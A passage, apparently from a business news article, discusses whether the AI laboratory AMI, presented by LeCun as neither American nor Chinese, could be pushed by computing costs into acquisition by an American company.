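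AMI could face the same pressure if its models need far more computing power than it can afford. Nvidia, AMD's larger rival, is already a shareholder, and LeBrun has twice sold a start-up to a bigger American company. But LeCun has presented AMI as one of the few leading AI laboratories that are neither American nor Chinese, and it would no longer be one if an American company bought it.
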